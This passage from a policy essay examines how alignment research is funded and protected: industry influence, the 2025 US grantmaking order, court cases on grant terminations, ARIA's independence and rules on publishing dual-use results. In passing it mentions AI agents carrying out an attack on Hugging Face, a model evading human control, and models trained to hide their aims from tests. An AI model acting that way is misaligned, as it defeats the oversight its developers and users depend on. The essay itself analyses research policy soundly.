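Industry might also widen research in some ways. *The field factor*, a study of industry publishing, starts from the hypothesis that companies encourage new combinations of knowledge because practical problems often need several disciplines. It also assumes that they discourage the most distant combinations, which may have no commercial use for years. If this holds in alignment, companies would support plenty of inventive research on making AI agents follow instructions, but less on the basic theory of goals.

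The most direct concern about public alignment research is that companies pay for some of it. AI developers contributed to the Alignment Project, whose rules allowed backers to score applications by their own criteria. Experience in medicine suggests taking this seriously. A 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues found that drug and medical device studies sponsored by manufacturers reported favourable results about 27 per cent more often than other studies. But a drug company usually has much more control over a trial it sponsors than OpenAI or Anthropic has over a grant from a shared fund with an independent selection board.

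Company money is therefore more likely to affect which alignment questions researchers ask than which answers they publish. An AI developer could put a proposal on the theory of goals at a disadvantage just by giving slightly higher scores to projects its own staff could use. Outsiders can't tell whether this happens without seeing the scores, so AISI could publish anonymised scores from each type of backer, with a short description of each application. If companies and philanthropists ranked the same proposals similarly, the concern would be much weaker.

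Dependence on companies' models may matter more than the money, because it affects even researchers whose grants are entirely public. A team that can only send questions to a model can study its answers, but not what happens inside it or how its aims change during training. Open models allow such research, but they may differ from the most capable models in the respects that matter. Researchers who hope to keep special access also have a reason to avoid embarrassing the company that grants it.

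How much research this prevents is hard to measure, since people rarely write down the projects they decided not to propose. A funder could test the effect of access by offering a random half of its grant holders access to leading models, and the other half computing power of equal value to use on open models. If the two groups' topics moved apart over the next two years, the funder would know how strongly access shapes the agenda. The experiment would miss researchers who never applied.

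### Is alignment research too focused on language models?

Most published alignment research concerns the kind of AI that already exists. Silva counted far more conference papers on interpretability, red-teaming and alignment training than on agent foundations. Conferences favour experiments, so the true imbalance is probably smaller.

Some critics inside the field think the field has settled on the problems that are easiest to study. In 2024, John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, compared most of his colleagues to a man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. Experiments on current models produce quick, visible results, which attract funding and recruits. Researchers who take on harder problems, such as what it means for a system to have a goal and whether that goal will stay the same as the system becomes more capable, spend years confused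 before they have results to show. On this view, funding favors research that shows progress, even if the progress has little to do with the main danger.

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who studies how the brain learns, has a different objection. He thinks the most dangerous future systems may learn more like human brains than like today's language models. If he is right, researchers could solve alignment for language models and still have to start again for these systems.

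Defenders of the current focus have a good answer to the second objection. Paul Christiano, who later founded the Alignment Research Center, argued in 2016 that people might build extremely capable AI with methods similar to existing ones. If so, researchers could start work on alignment at once, whereas they could say little about methods that didn't exist yet. Ten years later, this looks like a good forecast. Agents based on language models carried out the attack on Hugging Face, and such agents now help build their successors.

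The streetlight objection is harder to answer. Defenders of experimental work say experiments expose errors that theorists can make for decades without noticing, and that methods for current models may be good enough to supervise the AI systems that help align the next ones. But the second argument holds only if each generation of methods works well enough on the next generation of models, and ARC's diamond puzzle gives reason to doubt that.

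The two sides also overlap more than one would expect from their arguments. ARC's research is highly theoretical but concerns neural networks, including the kind used in language models. A mathematician can work on the structure of goals without expecting today's models to be replaced. Research seems most at risk when it neither helps with current products nor leads to an experiment within a year or two.

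This neglect also has causes other than funders' choices. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, for years the best-known organisation working on agent foundations, moved most of its effort to policy in 2024 because its leaders doubted that technical research would succeed in time. Theory does receive funding, but a large part of it, including Resolution's grant, now depends on the judgement of one philanthropic funder, Coefficient Giving.

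Automated researchers could make the concentration worse. They are most useful when a computer can score the result, and so far they have tried few new ideas. As automated experiments become cheaper, papers on measurable failures may multiply much faster than ideas about failures that nobody can measure yet.

### How much should go to the alternatives?

A government can decide which approaches to fund by comparing its own view of the field with what others already fund. Suppose its advisers think research on current models has an 80 per cent chance of leading to the methods that matter, and something else has a 20 per cent chance. Suppose also that each doubling of the money for an approach adds about the same benefit. The best division of the field's total budget is then 80 per cent for current models and 20 per cent for the alternatives.

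That doesn't mean the government should divide its own money the same way. Say companies and philanthropists already spend £100 million a year, of which £5 million goes to the alternatives, and the government adds £20 million. The alternatives should receive 20 per cent of the new total:

0.20 × £120 million = £24 million

Suppose other funders spend £100 million on alignment research, with £95 million going to the dominant approach and £5 million to the alternatives. A government with £20 million to add might agree that the dominant approach is the most promising, but think the alternatives should have a fifth of the total. It should then give them £19 million, which would bring them to £24 million out of £120 million. If it divided its money as the other funders do, the alternatives would get only £1 million and their share would stay at 5 per cent.

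The figures are invented, and the advisers might not agree on the 20 per cent. But the calculation shows why public steering can work against capture when private money is concentrated. It also shows how steering can make capture worse if ministers want quick results or reviewers reward the kind of proposal they know best.

The government might also struggle to spend the money well. £19 million would pay for 42 projects at the Alignment Project's average grant size, but Silva found only 37 papers on agent foundations from a six-year period. Many of the first proposals would probably be poor, and some established researchers would rename their existing work to qualify. It would make more sense to begin with a few long-term posts and small exploratory grants, and to increase the budget as more people learn the subject.

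## Which rules protect researchers once government has set the goal?

Suppose a government has funded several neglected approaches to alignment, and a new minister dislikes one of the projects. The minister could attack it at any of the four decision levels: cancelling the programme's budget, redefining the problem to exclude the project, having an official refuse to renew the grant, or delaying the team's paper. A rule that blocks only one of these routes gives the project little protection.

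### The US order on grantmaking

*Improving Oversight of Federal Grantmaking* (Federal Register, 2025), an executive order President Trump signed on 7 August 2025, gives political appointees a role in awarding individual research grants in the United States. It covers discretionary grants, for which an agency chooses the winners instead of following a formula set by Congress. Appointees, or people they designate, must approve every call for proposals and discuss applications with the review panel or programme staff before the agency makes an award. Appointees also review existing grants once a year.

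Where applicable, an award must "demonstrably advance the President's policy priorities". Agencies may still use peer review, but only as advice, and appointees must not "routinely defer" to it. At least one expert in the field must review each research proposal, and that expert can be the agency's own programme officer. Grants must also allow "termination for convenience", so an agency can end one because its priorities have changed, even if the researchers have done everything they promised.

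If NSF repeated its 2023 call for research on safe learning systems, an appointee would have to approve the topic at level 2 and could then reject individual winning proposals at level 3. A team that found a popular AI model evading human control might lose its grant at the next annual review without anyone having to mention the finding. The order would allow this, though no alignment grant appears to have ended this way.

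The government justifies the order on grounds of accountability. It describes tax revenue as money held in trust for the American people, and criticizes research that nobody can reproduce, high overheads, and applications so complicated that they favour universities with expert help. Many scientists have made the same complaints. Some of the remedies, such as writing funding calls in plain language and giving fewer awards to "repeat players", would also suit an alignment fund. Voters can also remove a president whose appointees waste their money, but they have no such power over peer reviewers.

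This argument works better for budgets and broad priorities than for single grants. Voters can form a view on whether the government spends too much on AI, but they can't tell whether an appointee was right to reject one of several thousand proposals, especially since the order doesn't require appointees to publish their reasons. NIH made 15,680 new and competing awards in the 2026 financial year, according to AAMC's *Tracking Two Years of Change in NIH Funding* (2026). Fifteen minutes is long enough to search a proposal for unwelcome words but not to judge the science, and spending even that on each would take about 3,900 hours, or a year's work for two people.

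In Vergano (2026), *White House proposes new rules giving political appointees final say*, Jules Barbati-Dajches of the Union of Concerned Scientists warned that politically connected industries could gain "a functional veto" over research into the risks of their products. AI companies are obvious candidates to gain such a veto.

### What happened to the grants

Many of the best-known terminations happened before the August order, under orders that Trump had signed in January 2025. By April 2026, the health department had terminated 1,392 NIH awards with $539 million still unspent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *NIH Grants Policy Under the Second Trump Administration* (2026). In the previous 13 years, NIH had ended fewer than six grants midway. NIH later reinstated many of the grants it had stopped or paused.

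The August order changed how NIH chooses new projects. About half of its institutes had relied mainly on a payline, a fixed cutoff in the peer-review scores. Since November 2025, NIH has told them to move away from paylines and weigh the scores alongside its priorities, plans and budgets. Dropping the cutoff did little harm to science, because reviewers are poor at ranking the best proposals. But the cutoff had made interference easy to spot, since anyone inside the agency could see when a proposal that met it went unfunded.

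Courts have given researchers partial protection. In June 2025 a federal judge called NIH's grant terminations "void and illegal" (Waldman 2025, *Federal Judge Deems Trump Administration’s Termination of NIH Grants Illegal*). Two months later the Supreme Court suspended the part of the ruling that restored the grants, because claims for the money probably belonged in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears contract disputes with the government. In a settlement that December, NIH agreed to put applications it had frozen, denied or withdrawn through ordinary peer review by the end of July 2026 (Seger 2026, *Legal Actions Yield Positive Results for NIH Grantees*). Some applicants would therefore have waited more than a year for a decision.

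Six University of California researchers did better with an argument about free speech. They sued in June 2025, and that same month a judge ordered three agencies to restore their grants. In May 2026 an appeals court agreed that the agencies had probably violated the First Amendment by ending grants because of the viewpoints the grants seemed to express. On 16 November the Supreme Court declined to hear the government's appeal, according to The Dispute Index's *Supreme Court turns away Trump appeal on UC research grant cuts* (2026). That left the ruling in place but did not endorse it. The government still says it may stop funding research that doesn't fit its priorities.

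A finding that an AI system is unsafe may not count as a viewpoint in this sense, so alignment researchers can't count on the ruling to protect them. Court protection also has a further limit. In August 2026, an appeals court blocked a mass freeze on climate and infrastructure grants but held that agencies can't be forced to pay them out, Guillén (2026) reported in *Appeals court blocks Trump’s mass freeze on Biden-era grants*.

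The White House budget office now wants to put the order into regulation. Its draft rule of May 2026 would let an agency suspend or terminate a grant whenever doing so is in the agency's interest, according to the Congressional Research Service's *May 2026 Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance for Federal Grants* (2026). The draft drew almost half a million responses, according to Roll Call's *Critics mount offensive against change to federal grant rules* (2026). Congress then paused the rule in a stopgap budget that passed the Senate 90 to 6 and the House 370 to 48, according to Nonprofit Brief's *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law* (2026).

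The pause applies only to the rule, not to the order, and ends on 11 December 2026 unless Congress renews it. Writing for a campaign group, Ngun (2026) said in *Protecting Research in the Final Stretch of 2026* that several agencies had already adopted parts of the unfinished rule, although NSF had scaled some of them back after public criticism.

### ARIA's independence and its secrecy

Britain's Parliament gave ARIA stronger protection from ministers than section 103 gives UKRI. Under the Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022, ministers set the agency's budget and appoint its chair, but they can direct its work only in the interests of national security. They also can't dissolve it until ten years after the Act passed. A minister who disliked Safeguarded AI could therefore cut ARIA's next budget, but couldn't order the agency to drop the programme.

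Parliament also left ARIA off the list of bodies covered by the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone ask a public authority for its records. Ministers argued that answering requests would burden a small agency that needed to move fast. Opposition MPs and transparency campaigners replied that ARIA would spend hundreds of millions of pounds of public money, and that even DARPA must answer such requests under American law.

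The burden would probably have been small. A body like ARIA can refuse a request if finding the information would take more than 18 hours. If it received 100 requests a year and each took the full 18 hours, the searches would occupy one employee. Deciding what to withhold takes extra time, so two employees might be a fairer estimate. The Act also has exemptions for trade secrets and for unfinished research that the researchers intend to publish.

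A better argument for the exemption is that it protects candour. A programme director who expects to read her emails in a newspaper may avoid writing that a famous professor's proposal is weak. But UKRI's staff manage under the same law, and secrecy harms researchers as well as journalists, because nobody can settle accusations about how grants were handled without records. In the California case, for example, the researchers said agencies had picked out grants by searching for words such as "diversity", and the government denied it.

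The National Audit Office examines ARIA's accounts, and Onwurah's committee has questioned the ARIA chair's role at Anthropic. But ARIA is exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, so outsiders must rely on another public body holding a copy if they want to see how ARIA handled that conflict of interest, or what its staff wrote to one another before they cancelled the £18 million competition. Parliament could remove the exemption without giving ministers any more power over ARIA's research.

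### Money that outlasts a minister

At level 1, a funder can protect a project by setting aside the money for all its years at the start. NIH usually releases money one year at a time, but it has begun to fund more projects in full up front. AAMC estimates that such projects made up 10 per cent of NIH's competitive research project grants in 2024 and 25 per cent in 2025. NIH made the change to gain budget flexibility, not to protect researchers from politicians, but it still shows the rule's cost, because paying for all of a project's years at once uses more of the current year's budget.

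Say a fund has £100 million a year and supports four-year projects that cost £1 million a year each. Normally it has 100 projects running and starts 25 new ones every year. If it decides to pay for each new project in full, it still owes money to the old ones:

| Year after the change | Owed to existing projects | Left for new projects | New projects at £4 million each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £75 million | £25 million | 6 |
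| 2 | £50 million | £50 million | 12 |
| 3 | £25 million | £75 million | 18 |
| 4 | £0 | £100 million | 25 |

The fund starts about half as many projects as usual over the first three years, then returns to normal. NIH's experience fits this pattern. The success rate for research project grants fell from 19 per cent in 2024 to 13 per cent in 2025. Applications rose by 13 per cent, but without that increase the rate would still have fallen to about 15 per cent. By 2026 the number of new and competing awards was only 2 per cent below its 2024 level, although Congress's limit on full funding may have helped. A new alignment fund has no old projects to pay for, so it could adopt the rule from its first day at little cost.

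Setting money aside doesn't help if the agency can take it back, so the grant agreement should list the permitted reasons for ending a project, such as misconduct or missed milestones, and give the team a written explanation and a right to appeal. An ARPA-style director would still need to stop work that is going badly, but could specify at the start which results would lead to that.

Governments can also reserve a fixed share of the research budget for problems that scientists choose themselves. The European Union's research programme for 2021 to 2027 gives about 17 per cent of its money to the European Research Council, which funds proposals in any field on merit alone. Reviewers hired by the council judged that around four-fifths of a sample of its finished projects had produced a breakthrough or a major advance. They had no comparison group, so their ratings are weak evidence of what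 the same scientists would have done with other grants.

The drawback became clear in the spring of 2020, when the council's president, Mauro Ferrari, wanted a special programme on Covid-19 and its governing scientists refused because they don't set topics. Ferrari resigned, though the scientists said they had already asked him to go. They could point to Covid research funded from other parts of the EU budget. A government that expects an emergency in AI can likewise keep its protected share if it has a separate budget for urgent problems. UKRI's curiosity-driven bucket isn't a protected share, because ministers can shrink it at the next budget.

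### Problems without chosen winners

The most important rule at level 2 is that ministers may name the problems they want researchers to work on, but may never choose the projects. UKRI works roughly this way, partly because of section 103 and partly by custom. Under this rule, a minister can't rescue an excellent project that reviewers have missed, and will still get the blame when a newspaper finds a silly one. Nobody has measured whether the rule improves research. The case for it is that reviewers know things ministers don't, and that ministers may be tempted to reward friends.

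A minister could evade the rule by describing a problem so narrowly that only one team could win. A call for alignment research should therefore be broad enough for several unrelated teams to compete. The Air Force's experience with open topics suggests that a broader call would also bring in better ideas.

Requiring each programme to back at least two rival approaches also protects researchers from a director's overconfidence. In 2020, the US government's Operation Warp Speed chose three main technologies for Covid vaccines and supported two companies in each. Both messenger RNA vaccines won emergency authorisation that December, although the technology had never produced a licensed vaccine. An early version of one of the protein vaccines worked poorly in older adults, and American regulators never authorised one of the two vaccines based on a modified virus.

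If the government had backed only protein vaccines, the most established of the three technologies, Americans would have waited much longer for a vaccine. Backing all three cost billions of dollars, and it worked partly because a clinical trial can show which vaccine is better. An alignment programme would have to support competing approaches for longer, without such a clear test. It should also check that the approaches really differ. Two teams that use different software to train the same kind of model on the same kind of data would technically satisfy the rule, but both could fail for the same reason.

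### The people who choose

Limited terms, like those at DARPA, stop any one director from shaping a field for decades. No study has separated their effect from the effects of the agency's other features. The drawbacks are easier to see. The agency loses experience when directors leave, and scientists have less reason to build careers around a funder's interests.

A fixed term can also protect a director from politicians, but only if politicians can't cut it short. By law, NSF's director serves a six-year term unless the president removes them sooner. Sethuraman Panchanathan resigned in April 2025 with more than a year left in his term, and by mid-November 2026 NSF had gone over a year and a half without a confirmed successor, according to Ngun. An alignment agency should let its board dismiss a director for misconduct or poor performance, and require the board to publish the reason.

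Companies that help fund research should have no vote on who receives the money. The Health Effects Institute in Boston, which studies air pollution, has worked this way since 1980. The US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry each provide about half of its core funding, and independent scientists choose the projects. In the 1990s, industry groups attacked two large studies linking fine particles in the air to early deaths. The institute had a separate team reanalyse the data. Although many of its corporate sponsors would have preferred a different result, it reported in 2000 that the original findings held up.

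The episode shows that companies will pay for research they don't control when government pays too and regulators take the results seriously. One episode can't prove that the institute is always impartial, though, and the reanalysis took about three years. If the Alignment Project has another round, AISI could let companies comment on whether an experiment is technically possible, but leave the scoring to people who don't work for them. Some companies might then give less, though OpenAI has already accepted similar terms.

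### Publishing bad news

The United States has had a useful rule for level 4 since 1985, when President Reagan directed that the results of federally funded fundamental research should stay unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". To keep such research secret for national security, the government has to classify it. The rule has helped universities work for DARPA without asking permission to publish each paper. It also lets foreign rivals read the results, which the Reagan administration accepted in exchange for faster progress at home.

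The directive doesn't stop a company from suppressing a study through a private contract. In the late 1980s the drug company Boots paid Betty Dong of the University of California, San Francisco, to compare its thyroid drug with three cheaper versions. She found that the drugs were equivalent and that switching could save American patients $356 million a year. A leading medical journal accepted her paper, but the contract required the company's consent to publish. Boots refused, the university's lawyers would not defend her, and she withdrew the paper in January 1995. It appeared more than two years later, after the dispute became public.

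An alignment researcher who needs special access to a company's model could sign a similar clause. A public funder should refuse to support any project that lets a company or an official veto the results. It can give the company 30 days to correct errors and identify trade secrets, after which the team may publish. Some companies will refuse access on these terms, and the research will then have to use open models. That would be a real loss, but publicly funded research is also of little use if it produces only findings the company likes.

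Officials can also control publication through expenses. According to Vergano, the draft US rule would let grant holders charge the cost of a conference only if the agency had "expressly approved" it in the grant, even if the conference was announced after the grant was awarded. AI researchers publish mainly at conferences, so an official could make an awkward result harder to present by withholding approval, without changing the paper itself.

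### When openness could do harm

Free publication is hardest to defend when an alignment result also makes AI more capable or more dangerous. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train AI systems from people's judgements of their behaviour. They meant it as a step toward safer systems, and it made language models better at following instructions. It also helped turn them into products such as ChatGPT. Silverstein and Ganguli's research on optimisers could have a similar double effect.

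Almost any method that makes AI more reliable also makes it more useful, so a ban on publishing such methods would end most public alignment research. A more reasonable rule would restrict details that give someone a specific, dangerous ability, such as working instructions for training a model to hide its aims from every known test. A team can usually report that the tests failed without publishing the instructions.

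The authors shouldn't make this decision alone. Suppose ten teams independently find the same dangerous method, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly thinking it safe to publish. The chance that at least one of them publishes is:

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65 per cent

Companies and ministers shouldn't decide on restrictions either, because an unwelcome result may hurt them. AISI's policy is to settle restrictions case by case, so a team is unsure of its rights until it has a result that somebody dislikes.

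A dispute over bird flu research shows why the danger of an experiment should be considered before it begins. In 2011 two teams altered the H5N1 virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. That December, after the experiments were finished and the papers had gone to journals, an expert American advisory board asked the teams to leave out key details. The board reversed its decision in March 2012 after seeing revised versions, by 12 votes to 6 in the more disputed case. The Dutch government also made one team apply for an export licence before it could publish.

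For publicly funded alignment research, a small standing panel should decide whether to delay publication. A national academy could appoint alignment researchers, security specialists and people from outside both fields for fixed terms. The panel would review risky projects before they started, and any paper that an author, the funder or an affected company referred to it. Officials and companies could give evidence but not vote. If the panel did not act within 30 days, the team could publish. The panel could order a delay of up to 90 days, similar to the time security researchers often give a software company to fix a flaw, and would have to give written reasons for any extension. A government that wanted to keep work secret permanently would have to use its ordinary classification powers and accept responsibility for doing so.

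The panel's workload should be manageable. If 60 projects produced two papers each and people referred 5 per cent of them, it would have six cases. The panel would sometimes be too cautious, and it couldn't bind privately funded researchers or those in other countries. Delay is also less useful than it used to be, because AI agents can now try hundreds of methods in a few days and may soon rediscover whatever the panel holds back. The panel should therefore ask what anyone will do with the extra time. Three months may be enough for companies to repair a flaw in their models, but if nobody is working on a repair, secrecy mainly prevents other researchers from finding one.
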